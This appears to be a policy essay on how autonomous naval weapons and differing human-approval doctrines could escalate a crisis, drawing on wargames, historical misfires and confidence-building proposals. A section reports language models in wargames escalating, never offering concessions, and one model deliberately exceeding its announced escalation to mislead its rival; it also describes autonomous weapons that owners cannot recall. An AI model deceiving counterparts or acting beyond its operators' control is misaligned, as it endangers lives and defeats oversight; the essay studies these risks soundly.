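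Restraint over the loss of a drone does not always contain a crisis, because the drone's intrusion can start a sequence that soon puts people in danger. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then sent aircraft to bomb the base it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel responded with strikes on air defences and military positions near Damascus. The Forge attributes the spiral to the drone, but Iran did not go to war over its loss, and the largest escalation came after a crewed jet was shot down.

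People steered these aircraft remotely or set their routes beforehand, and none could decide to fire on an attacker. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how boldly a rival would attack an autonomous vessel, but they are reasonable evidence of how an owner responds to losing one, because nobody dies in that case either.

### When the machine may shoot back

An attacker risks return fire from the target and retaliation by the target's owner. Taking the crew off a ship reduces the risk of retaliation, but letting the ship fire on its own can restore the risk of return fire.

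Suppose an attacker gains 5 from destroying a patrol vessel. It loses 50 if its own crewed ship is destroyed, 2 if its own uncrewed vessel is destroyed, and 30 if there is retaliation. The attacker's expected result is 5, minus the chance of losing its own vessel times 50 if crewed or 2 if uncrewed, minus the chance of retaliation times 30.

| Target | Attacker uses | Chance of losing its own vessel | Chance of retaliation | Attacker expects |
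|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed warship | crewed ship | 0.5 | 0.8 | −44 |
| Uncrewed vessel waiting for approval, link jammed | crewed ship | 0 | 0.1 | +2 |
| Autonomous vessel | crewed ship | 0.5 | 0.1 | −23 |
| Autonomous vessel | uncrewed vessel | 0.5 | 0.1 | +1 |

An autonomous vessel deters crewed ships quite well, even though its owner is unlikely to retaliate for its loss, but it does not deter other machines. The main effect of autonomy would then be that states probe each other with machines, which would fight each other while the crews stayed back.

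The approving state's vessels have the reverse weakness. They can fire on another machine without waiting for an operator, but they need an operator's approval to fire on people. If the delegating state jams the link and sends sailors to attack, the vessels cannot fire on them.

Autonomous return fire also changes which state has to restrain itself. If a delegating state's uncrewed vessel fires back and kills 30 of the approving state's sailors, the delegating state may have lost only the vessel. The approving state may have started the incident, but it is now in the position of Lin-Greenberg's three teams that wanted to strike. Autonomy could thus lead to fewer attacks but more deaths in those that happen. Since deaths seem to drive retaliation, one such incident might worsen the crisis more than the sinking of a dozen drones.

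Navies often harass each other in peacetime without attacking, by following closely, crossing each other's bows and switching on targeting radars. If the Reaper had been an armed drone set to treat a fighter on a collision course as hostile, it might have killed a pilot who had been ordered only to spray fuel. Leys adds that even the owner cannot be certain when such a weapon will fire first, since it could do so because of a fault or because its software adopts a strategy that no commander foresaw. A careful rival would stay further away, but a less careful one, used to harassing remotely operated drones without consequence, might not realise that this weapon was different until it had lost a crew.

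An operator on shore can wait longer before firing than either a captain at sea or a vessel operating autonomously. The captain may have to fire at an approaching ship to save the 200 people aboard his own. The operator risks only the vessel, and can wait to see whether the ship turns away. Controlling an uncrewed vessel remotely probably gives a state its best chance of avoiding a wrongful attack on people. It also gives the rival the most inviting target, because the rival knows that the operator can wait.

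### What a lost vessel is worth

Retaliation usually aims to inflict about as much harm as the other side did. Two governments can roughly compare harm by counting deaths, but they have no such common measure for sunken machines. The approving state might regard its patrol vessels as equipment it expects to lose. The delegating state might rely on its own to make its line around the islet believable, so that losing one without responding would cast doubt on the whole line. The reverse is possible too, if the delegating state has bought hundreds of cheap vessels and thinks of them as ammunition.

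Suppose a vessel is worth 2 to the approving state and 10 to the delegating state. The approving state sinks one as a limited warning. The delegating state has lost 10, and if it knows how little its rival values a single vessel, it will see that it has to sink five to inflict the same loss. Five for one looks like a large escalation to the approving state, so the exchange grows even though neither side has misjudged the other's values.

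The danger is greater if the two states misjudge how each other would respond to the loss of an uncrewed vessel. The approving state's officers, who would treat such a loss as minor, may assume that the other side would do the same. A shot they intend as a warning would then escalate the conflict inadvertently. The delegating state can make the opposite mistake and leave its rival's vessels alone because it wrongly expects retaliation, which would keep the peace by accident.

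Repeated small attacks are harder to handle than a single one. Suppose the approving state has 20 vessels and needs 12 to patrol the strait. If its rival sinks one a week, the patrol fails after nine weeks, although no single loss seemed worth a war. Schelling called such gradual encroachment "salami tactics". The approving state could station a crewed warship among the vessels to raise the stakes of each attack, but research on tripwires gives it little assurance that the sailors' presence would deter the rival. It would do better to have replacements ready and enough surviving firepower to sink a landing force, because those protect the islet even if no one feels obliged to retaliate for the loss of a machine.

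## How accidents and misread actions escalate between unlike forces

One of the delegating state's vessels could attack a ship in the strait and kill sailors even though nobody in its government wanted that ship attacked. The approving state would still have to decide what the attack meant and how to respond. Its ministers might need an hour or more, and meanwhile the delegating state's other vessels would keep acting on their settings.

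### Seventy minutes in the strait

In the following hypothetical sequence, nothing malfunctions. The delegating state has gone on alert overnight, which allows its vessels to fire on any warship inside the marked zone around the islet.

1. 14:00. A corvette of the approving state turns to avoid a ferry and strays 400 metres into the zone. One of the delegating state's vessels fires two missiles. The corvette's automatic guns stop one, and the other kills 12 sailors.
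2. 14:02. The approving state's uncrewed vessels could sink the attacker without asking anyone, because it has no crew. The fleet commander tells them to wait, since he doesn't know whether a war has begun. He does order his ships to jam the attacker's radio links.
3. 14:10. The delegating state's headquarters learns of the attack. Nobody there ordered it, but nobody can yet say whether the vessel followed its settings, malfunctioned or received a false command.
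4. 14:25. A frigate of the approving state enters the zone to rescue the corvette's crew. Another vessel, still on its alert setting, fires on the frigate and kills five.
5. 14:30. The delegating state orders all its vessels to cease fire. Because of the jamming, the order does not reach the ones nearest the frigate.
6. 15:10. The approving state's ministers have seen two attacks and no sign of a ceasefire. They approve a strike on the crewed ship that they believe directs the vessels, and 40 people die.

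Both attacks by the machines were inadvertent escalation, because the vessels did what their owner had set them to do. The strike at 15:10 was deliberate, and most governments would probably have defended it.

The approving state's slowness helped at first, because a commander who had to ask for approval was less likely to start a battle over one stray shot. But the slowness stopped helping once the frigate sailed into the zone. A slow reply is safe only if the slower side keeps its ships away from the other side's machines while it decides, and a commander with wounded sailors in the water will find that hard to order. The commander meant the jamming as protection, but it removed the delegating state's only quick way to show that it wanted to stop.

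### Whether anyone ordered the shot

The approving state's ministers know whose vessel fired, but they must judge why. The delegating government may have ordered this attack, or it may have ordered only the setting under which the vessel fired. The vessel may have made a mistake, or an outsider may have deceived it or taken control of it.

Brookings's list of ways military AI might start a crisis includes model errors that engineers can identify, model errors that they cannot, and signals distorted by nature. Errors that engineers cannot identify are the most awkward diplomatically, because the state that owns the system may open all its records and still be unable to show what went wrong.

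Often there will be no records to inspect. The Defense Science Board suggested fitting autonomous weapons with a "black box" that could be used to explain their actions afterwards. Leys sees some merit in this but doubts that an after-the-fact report would help much once a malfunction had led to fighting. The approving state could also destroy the evidence. If its vessels had sunk the attacker at 14:02, as its rule allowed, the black box would have sunk with it.

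Ministers may then judge the first attack by what happens next, and a second shot is easy to misread. Suppose they put the chance that the delegating government ordered the first attack at 0.3, and the chance that an ordered attack would be followed by another within the hour at 0.8. If they regard accidents as rare, isolated events, they might put the chance of a second shot after an accidental first one at 0.05. The second shot then raises their estimate that the attack was deliberate to 0.87.

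That reasoning suits human error, because a crew that hears of a mistaken shot will usually take more care. Vessels with the same software and alert setting will tend to repeat the mistake whenever the situation recurs. If ministers allow for this and give a second unordered shot a probability of 0.6, their estimate rises only to 0.36. The approving state's experience is with human operators, so its ministers are more likely to make the first calculation.

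### Who faces whom

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation expects that humans will have to deter machines, and that machines will have to deter both humans and each other. Adding the familiar case of two human forces gives four pairings. In the table, "human" means that a person approves each shot, and the side named first fires first.

| Pairing | Time before the reply | Chances to stop | How each side reads restraint |
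|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | minutes to days | before every shot, on both sides | each guesses at the other's motive, and can ask |
| Human and machine | seconds | before the human side's shots | the machine does not register it unless its program provides for it |
| Machine and human | minutes to days | before the human side's reply | people may mistake a machine with no permitted target for a patient one |
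| Machine and machine | seconds | a recall, programmed limits or empty magazines | neither weapon registers it |

Slowness alone does not make a confrontation between two human forces safe, because a person who is cut off, frightened and armed can be as dangerous as a badly set machine. When American depth charges hit the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis, its captain could not reach Moscow and came close to firing a nuclear torpedo (Keating, 2026, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*).

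An approving state and a delegating state form one of two mixed pairings, depending on which shoots first. In these pairings, people are prone to mistake a weapon's inaction for restraint. If a delegating state's vessel does nothing while a warship passes 100 metres outside its zone, the warship's captain may conclude that the other side wants calm and come closer next time. But the vessel's inaction did not reflect a decision to hold fire, and its behaviour will not signal a growing risk of attack before the warship crosses into the zone.

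In work for RAND, Laird raised the opposite concern, that a machine may treat a pause as an opening. Whether it does depends on how its designers have programmed it. Suppose a vessel attacks whenever the expected damage to the enemy exceeds its own expected loss. While the enemy is shooting, the expected damage is 6 units and the expected loss is 8, so the vessel holds back. The enemy then stops shooting as a gesture, the expected loss drops to 3, and the vessel attacks. A person would see the same opportunity but might also see a chance of peace. For software to take that chance into account, the designers have to put a value on ending the fight. If an attack throws away a 50 per cent chance of a ceasefire worth 20, the net value of attacking is 6 − 3 − 10, or −7, and the vessel keeps waiting.

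James Johnson, a University of Aberdeen scholar quoted by Keating, makes a similar point about AI in general, saying that a system built around fixed goals may miss a chance to de-escalate even without malfunctioning. This fits the delegating state's patrol vessels less well, because they fire at warships in a zone, and a pause makes them neither more nor less likely to do so.

People exploit restraint too. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI team each played the American National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The humans decided not to defend two outlying island groups by force, but they sent escorts through a Chinese blockade and told Beijing that they considered its attack on a satellite an act of war. China backed down. The AI team was more cautious, and China invaded. One exercise proves little, but this one gives reason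 to doubt that machines always escalate or that caution always calms a crisis.

### Five invented crises

Leys drew his five scenarios from real crises, and autonomy plays a different role in each. In one, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a jet carrying Turkish politicians in Turkish airspace. Moscow suspects the targeting system malfunctioned, but nobody can check. Turkey demands military action from the United States, which would rather not fight Russia. Washington can treat the shot as a possible accident, largely regardless of whether Moscow's account is true, and call for inspections or a withdrawal of the batteries.

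Another scenario begins with a Chinese drone harassing an American F-35 that is flying with four autonomous aircraft over the South China Sea. One of the autonomous aircraft perceives a danger to the pilot and rams the drone. Nobody dies, but each government accuses the other of recklessness, and both send more uncrewed patrols. Leys concludes that autonomy may make such crises more likely but less dangerous. Lin-Greenberg expects much the same of drones.

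Two of the scenarios are mainly about commitment. In Korea, Congress wants robotic sentries to replace American soldiers on the border, and the South Korean government worries that the United States would care less about losing robots. The United States could respond by programming weapons to strike if enough North Korean troops crossed the border, and to cut their own communications at that moment so nobody could call them off. A computer glitch or a large military exercise might then start a war. In the Middle East, autonomous aircraft let a president enforce a "redline" against a dictatorship without risking pilots, which might strengthen other American commitments. The dictatorship is far weaker than the United States, so this scenario has little bearing on the strait.

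In the last and worst scenario, an autonomous American aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks. The clash destroys both machines and their logs. In the war that follows, each side wrecks much of the other's satellite communications. The UN arranges a ceasefire after two weeks, but the United States can't contact the autonomous submersibles it has sent to sink any Chinese warship they meet. After one of them sinks a cruiser, Washington has to admit that it can't call off the others, and China leaves the talks.

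Doubt about the cause of a shot helps to end the crisis over the Turkish jet but worsens the one over the Chinese radar. Its effect seems to depend on the position of the government that has to respond. In the Turkish case, the United States had lost none of its own people and was looking for a way out of the crisis. In the Chinese case, two governments were already close to fighting. The approving state at 14:10 falls between these cases because it doesn't want a war but has lost its own sailors.

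The human-approval rule also has an advantage once a war is under way, because a state that follows it can promise a ceasefire and keep it even if it has lost contact with its submersibles. This does not hold if the state has approved attacks in advance.

### RAND's game about thinking machines

In the wargame behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), people played out a crisis of this sort. Yuna Wong, who worked on the game, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China is the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all four have AI and autonomous weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

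According to RAND, the speed of the autonomous systems in its wargame led to inadvertent escalation. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that the humans neither expected nor could manage. The fighting reached people, although the researchers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy only each other while nobody much cared. Wong says the first deaths "really raised the temperature". This agrees with Lin-Greenberg's games, in which only the teams that had lost a crew wanted to strike back.

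Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. This new kind of signal may work less well at sea than in a wargame, because a rival can't see the setting and may suspect a bluff. Even if the rival believes it, the signal carries a risk that moving a warship doesn't, because the weapons really are more likely to fire without human approval.

RAND calls the report exploratory, and a single game is weak evidence. The players knew that the subject was AI, which may have encouraged them to use it boldly. Every side also had autonomous weapons, so the game did not isolate the effect of a difference in doctrine. RAND's warning that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation, is a prediction, not a measurement. Still, an essay in War on the Rocks argues that a game played once or twice is valuable partly because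 it shows how players reach their decisions. The escalation in this game is also informative because it surprised people who had set out to look for it.

### A misfire near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the American president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and some had fired on a helicopter. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

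The group's commander asked to switch on a new AI system that linked the defences of all the ships. Operating fully autonomously, it would make the ships 25 to 30 per cent more effective because they would fire faster. The teams could let the system choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while a human fired, or leave both decisions to humans. They could also order the ships to hold fire in various circumstances. The researchers varied what the teams read about the system's accuracy (70–85 per cent or 95–99 per cent) and about how well the crew had trained with it.

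The next part of the script was the same whatever a team recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer in the AI-enabled network opened fire on the militia boats and killed many of the people aboard. Some teams then read that China was moving to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. Others read that China had denounced the United States and announced exercises, but had pulled its boats away from the carrier group.

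An earlier version of the paper, with 107 players in 21 teams, found that China's conduct after the misfire affected what the teams recommended. The system's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically clear effect on the first decision, though the results leaned towards an effect of accuracy. If the lack of a clear effect holds up, it is slightly worrying, because the two levels of accuracy are far apart. Over 300 judgements, a 99 per cent accurate system makes three errors on average, and an 80 per cent accurate one makes 60.

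Human caution did not prevent the misfire either. Keating, a journalist at Vox, played a version in which the teams advised China's leader. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans, and the United States moved towards a formal alliance with Taiwan. The game shows that experienced people want to keep human approval even when told that the machine is reliable and faster. It doesn't show that human approval fails, because the designers had written the misfire into the game.

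In both versions, the players represent the side whose weapon misfired, so they know it did not perform as intended. The other side in the strait has a harder problem, because it must judge what happened from only the wreckage and its rival's word.

### Language models as players

The Stanford and Hoover researchers also had large language models play the game, with each model simulating whole teams of experts. In the earlier version, GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. Both models differed from the humans on the central question of how much autonomy to give the weapon. GPT-3.5 was more willing to let it fire automatically, while GPT-4 preferred to let it choose targets and leave the firing to people.

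Other results suggest that the models were poor stand-ins for experts. Their simulated players hardly ever disagreed. When Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, the decisions did not change significantly. Adding the president's three priorities made GPT-3.5 choose to fire on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of 100, although one of them was to avoid escalation.

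Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against each other as leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. Eight of the 30 actions available to them involved a concession, and no model chose any of those eight in 329 turns. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, had formed a similar impression from her own tests. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," Futurism quotes her as saying.

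In one of Payne's games, Claude took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and then lost to a sudden escalation. This gives some support to the idea that a machine may mistake restraint for weakness, although plenty of human leaders have done the same. In another game, Claude deliberately and repeatedly went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 suggested that Claude might be unable to control its own escalation. A real government could make the same mistake about the delegating state and excuse a planned attack as a malfunction.

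Payne also built in accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. Two of the three times a model reached all-out nuclear war, it did so through such an accident. In both cases the model had already chosen an extreme action, so reaching all-out war took only a small further escalation.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the models and how much from the games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, played by AI. In two versions, the players set their own aims and avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third, the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players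 describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered. Running the same model many more times wouldn't settle the question either, because it would measure the model's bias more precisely without showing that it is a bias.

The simulations are closer to a test of AI advisers than of AI weapons, because none of the models controlled a weapon and a patrol vessel is unlikely to rely on a chatbot to decide each shot. The finding about objectives is probably the one that best applies to armed vessels, since someone has to give them objectives too. An order to hold a zone regardless of losses could make a vessel act aggressively even if its software had no built-in bias toward aggression.

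### Flash crashes and flash wars

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 9 per cent within minutes and recovered in less than an hour. Automated trading programs had been reacting to each other's sales. Keating cites Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, which uses the crash to explain the danger of a *flash war*, a conflict in which two sides' weapons set each other off before people can intervene. Leys makes the same comparison.

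A market crash caused by competing trading programs is a good comparison for how accidental escalation starts. Neither trader needs to want a crash, each program may work as designed, and nobody can test beforehand how a program will behave against a competitor's secret one. Rival navies have even less chance to test their software together.

The comparison is weaker on how such an event ends. The fall in 2010 stopped after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. The exchanges later cancelled trades at the most absurd prices, and American regulators introduced further automatic halts. An exchange can halt trading because every trader has accepted its authority, and the halt binds them all at once. Nobody has that authority over two rival fleets, and nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship. The delegating state could program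 its vessels to stop after two shots until a person allowed a third, but if the other side kept firing, the vessels could not fire back during the pause. Researchers have started to look for substitutes for a halt that binds both sides, for instance in a tabletop exercise reported by Breaking Defense (2024).

An exchange of fire is limited, however, by the number of weapons on hand. If each side has 20 vessels in the strait with eight missiles apiece, the two fleets can fire 320 missiles, and then the exchange stops until crews reload. It might be over in a few minutes, too fast for anyone to prevent, but it could not spread to the mainland by itself. Whether it became a war would depend on how the two governments reacted to the wreckage, and on whether any of the wrecked vessels had carried people.

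The human-approval rule only partly interrupts such an exchange, because it does not cover shots at other machines. If the state with this rule always let its machines fire on other machines without approval, the uncrewed parts of both fleets could still destroy each other very quickly.

### Supervised weapons that hit the wrong target

A person who approves or supervises each shot can still let a mistaken one through. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The operators had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification. Ten days later a Patriot killed an American navy pilot. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) counts several friendly aircraft lost to Patriots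 that year, even though human operators were in the loop. Leys notes that the army had trained operators to trust the software when threats moved too fast for human reactions.

The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made nearly the opposite error. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and he authorised the shot. Navy investigators found that the equipment had worked and put much of the blame on stress.

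People accepted a machine's mistake in the Tornado case and misreported a machine's correct reading on the *Vincennes*. An operator is therefore most useful with a source of information other than the weapon's own classification, and with time to compare the two. In the strait, an operator who sees only a symbol marked "warship" and has eight seconds to press a button does little to protect a ferry. Experience with AI may make people less inclined to trust machines blindly, as Horowitz suggests, but the Patriot had been in service for almost two decades when it shot down the Tornado in 2003.

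These cases do not show how often supervision works, because a mistaken shot leaves wreckage and prompts an inquiry, while an operator who checks again and holds fire leaves at most a log entry. Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed a false warning of a nuclear attack in 1983, is famous partly because such stories rarely become public.

### Whether "the machine did it" calms a rival

The delegating state will probably tell its rival that nobody ordered the attack on the corvette. The best argument that this could help is that it gives both governments an excuse to avoid escalating, which they want to do anyway. Leys writes, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." The approving state's ministers can tell their public that the attack was a technical failure and demand an inquiry instead of revenge.

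In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. India admitted this two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation, but did not retaliate. That restraint between nuclear-armed rivals is encouraging, but the missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and the two countries were not in a crisis at the time.

A government can easily claim that an attack was an accident, even if it ordered the attack. If the approving state thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the shot was unintended, and expects its rival to claim an accident in either case, the claim should not change that estimate. A step that sacrifices some military advantage could change it. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the delegating state would pull its whole fleet out of the strait for a week after a real accident, but only a 10 per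 cent chance after a planned attack, because it would want to exploit the attack. A withdrawal would then raise the estimate to 93 per cent, and a refusal to withdraw would lower it to 51 per cent.

Even a rival that believes the explanation may not forgive. Leys cites a study that found people hold civilian and military leaders no less responsible for a bad outcome when an autonomous weapon caused it. This seems reasonable, because somebody in the delegating state chose to let the vessels fire without human approval, and the approving state had presumably warned that this would happen.

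Iran rejected the American explanation that the *Vincennes* had shot down its airliner by mistake, and called the attack a crime. The United States eventually paid compensation to the victims' families without admitting liability. Yet Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks after the attack, and some historians think its leaders had taken the attack as a sign that the United States was about to join the war. If they are right, Iran backed down because it did not believe the attack was an accident. But Iran was exhausted after eight years of war and far weaker than the United States. A state as strong as its rival would have less reason to back down.

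Blaming the machine is also harder for the approving state. It has told the world that a person approves every lethal attack, so if one of its vessels kills sailors, its rival will assume that somebody meant to. The state can't blame the machine without admitting that its rule failed, but it can blame and punish an officer. India dismissed three officers over the missile that landed in Pakistan. If a delegating state's vessel worked as intended, the state can dismiss only the people who decided how to set it, and they may be the ones negotiating.

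## Arrangements that can work without a shared doctrine

The approving state and the delegating state could agree that warships keep their distance from uncrewed vessels, or that a government calls its rival after one of its own weapons attacks by mistake, even if they never agree on who should decide to fire. Strategists call such steps *confidence-building measures*. States take them, alone or together, to make an unwanted war less likely without giving up any weapons. Most are political promises rather than treaties, so governments can adopt or drop them quickly.

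A measure is more useful if it helps even when only one side follows it, and if the other side would notice a breach. Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, writes in *Autonomy and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) that a rival can observe an uncrewed vessel's position, movements, lights and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it carries weapons. The rival cannot readily check whether the vessel is under remote control, what would make it return fire, or how many others are nearby. Shugart advises governments to make rules only about what they can observe, because mistrustful rivals will suspect breaches of any other rule whether or not any occur.

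| Measure | Problem it addresses | If only one side follows it | Would the rival notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of behaviour | harassment and dangerous manoeuvres | fewer incidents, but the other side may take advantage | usually, though each may blame the other |
| Notice of where autonomous weapons operate | ships straying among weapons that fire on their own | still useful to every captain who reads it | only when a vessel appears or fires outside the area |
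| Markings and signals | captains not knowing what a vessel will do | helps only if the rival believes the signal | a missing signal, yes; a false one, rarely |
| Channel for explaining incidents | accidents that look like planned attacks | little use, apart from open broadcasts | silence, yes; a lie, often not |
| Limit on nuclear launch | a machine starting a nuclear war | removes that side's own risk | probably not |

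### Rules of behaviour at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other by cutting across bows and aiming guns, and some collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships to stay well clear of each other, banned mock attacks and shining searchlights at a ship's bridge, and called for several days' warning of exercises that would endanger shipping. Officers from the two navies met regularly to review complaints. The agreement did not require either side to change its weapons or doctrine, and a captain could watch the other side's ships to see whether they were complying.

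According to CNAS, collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe, but Soviet ships were still "shouldering" American ones in the 1980s. The best-known case, in the Black Sea in February 1988, arose from a dispute over whether American warships could pass through waters the Soviet Union claimed. The two states in the strait claim the same water, so they would probably have the same trouble.

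The United States and China have rules for encounters at sea and in the air: a 2014 memorandum, a 2015 supplement on aircraft, and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies share. In War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart explains that the 2014 memorandum and the Code appear to exclude uncrewed warships because of how they define a warship. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but it doesn't cover blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its control link. Uncrewed vessels may also be unable to use the specified radio frequencies. Shugart adds that the Russian pilot who brought down an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023 would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had been crewed.

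The gap on jamming is serious in the strait case, because the approving state's jamming kept its rival's ceasefire order from reaching the vessels near the frigate. A ban on jamming control links would have let the order through, but it would favour the approving state, whose vessels depend more on their links. The delegating state would therefore want something in return.

Better wording would not guarantee compliance either. CNAS records several times when Chinese warships risked colliding with American ones despite the memorandum, and warns that in a crisis a government could treat a breach as a reason to escalate. The China-India border offers some encouragement. Agreements between the two countries did not prevent deadly clashes there in 2020, but the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, which probably kept the death toll down.

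### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would set written rules for how autonomous craft behave near other states' forces, mainly at sea and in the air. States would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would have a way to settle questions, possibly including a hotline. The agreement would not have to be legally binding. Its main attraction is that states can see whether a rival's vessel obeys the rules even if they cannot inspect its software.

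Horowitz and Scharre compare this with prize law, which governed the capture of ships in wartime. European captains who were out of contact with their governments followed shared rules about which ships they could attack, when they could use force and how to protect crews. An autonomous vessel that loses its radio link is in much the same position.

The best rules are those a state would hurt itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could announce that its autonomous vessels will return fire but never fire first. If every state adopted this "shoot-second" posture, no properly working autonomous vessel would start a battle.

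In the strait, a shoot-second rule would have saved the corvette, which had strayed into the zone but had not fired. It would also let a landing force that held its fire sail past the delegating state's vessels unharmed. The delegating state's vessels would no longer fire automatically on ships that crossed the line around the islet, which is what made its threat believable. The state might accept the rule for patrols in open water but refuse it close to the islet.

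The rule also requires each side to hold fire until it is attacked, but CNAS notes that naval warfare with missiles tends to favor whichever side attacks effectively first. Horowitz and Scharre cite a warning from the First World War, when submarines had to surface to follow prize law. Surfacing exposed them to attack, so navies abandoned the rules and sank ships without restriction. Uncrewed vessels are at least better suited than crewed ones to shooting second, since no sailors are at risk.

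### Notice of where the weapons are

The delegating state could announce where its vessels may fire on their own. Navies already publish warnings of missile tests and gunnery practice, and ships steer around the areas. Such notice works even if the other side offers none, because the corvette's captain would have steered around the ferry differently if he had known that the line was 400 metres away and that the vessels behind it were on alert.

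One objection is that notice reveals the vessels' positions, but it reveals less if it names a larger area. If a rival's aircraft can search 200 square kilometres an hour, it can find vessels within half an hour in an area of 100 square kilometres. In an area of 2,000 square kilometres, the search could take ten hours. But a larger area gives captains a vaguer warning and closes more of a busy strait to merchant ships.

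A harder problem is that a declared zone can serve as a territorial claim. If the approving state's warships keep out of the zone for a year, the delegating state can cite their absence as evidence that it controls the islet. It might then move the line two kilometres outward, and do so again the year after. The approving state therefore has a reason to sail through the zone to protect its own claim, even though the notice was meant to keep its ships out.

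States could instead agree to keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas, but Horowitz and Scharre see the same difficulty. The most dangerous places are those where governments disagree about ownership, and a government may fear that withdrawing part of its forces would weaken its claim to the territory. They think such areas would work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists. An article in War on the Rocks proposes temporary areas, announced during a crisis, in which uncrewed craft would operate only without weapons. A rival can sometimes verify this by looking, at least when the weapons are mounted on deck.

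A written disclaimer might help too. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provides that nothing a state does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens its territorial claim. A similar clause would let the approving state's captains avoid the zone for safety without conceding the islet. But both governments would have to agree to it, and the delegating state may prefer to keep the advantage it gains when those captains stay away.

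### Lights and labels

A vessel could signal how autonomous it is with a light, a flag or a radio broadcast. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. The pilot's signal is credible because the missiles are really there, but a navy could switch on an "autonomous" light whether or not the vessel was operating autonomously. The delegating state would be tempted to bluff by leaving the light on permanently, and other states could then no longer use it to tell the vessel's current setting.

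Even an honest label can mislead. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, and a foreign captain knows far less about them. If "supervised" means to one navy that someone approves each shot, and to the other that someone could in theory stop it, the label creates false confidence. Horowitz and Scharre think a signal that people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

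A notice that a vessel is out of control is probably more useful than a label stating how autonomous it is. Ordinary ships that cannot manoeuvre already show two red lights, one above the other, so that others keep clear. War on the Rocks suggests a similar notice for an uncrewed craft that has "gone rogue". The owner has good reason to send it honestly, because it protects other ships and may help the owner avoid retaliation. A government could also send it falsely to disown an attack it had ordered, but doing so repeatedly would make its whole fleet look unsafe.

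### The South China Sea exercise

Shugart developed these ideas into draft measures and tested them in an exercise with Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by a participant whose organisation helped to pay for the project, describes the scenario, which is set in 2030. China is holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands, and the United States has sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides have large numbers of autonomous craft in the area. The players, who included American officials, military officers and AI experts, worked in groups to consider how the crisis might develop under different sets of confidence-building measures.

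They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused or cheated, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart gave three reasons. The United States would concede little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. A public declaration would put pressure on China. An accident is also less likely when at least one side behaves predictably, just as a careful driver has fewer crashes than a reckless one on the same roads. The first reason suggests that a declaration would change American behaviour very little, so most of the benefit would have to come from telling others what to expect.

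War on the Rocks reports, however, that the measures might fail in a full-blown crisis, partly because both governments might want to use uncrewed craft as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a step between protesting and killing people. A rule that protected drones as if they had crews would remove that step. This is a real drawback, since the available evidence suggests that governments respond more mildly to the loss of a machine. The results also reflect only what players expected in a single exercise, and Founders Pledge does not mention any Chinese officials among them.

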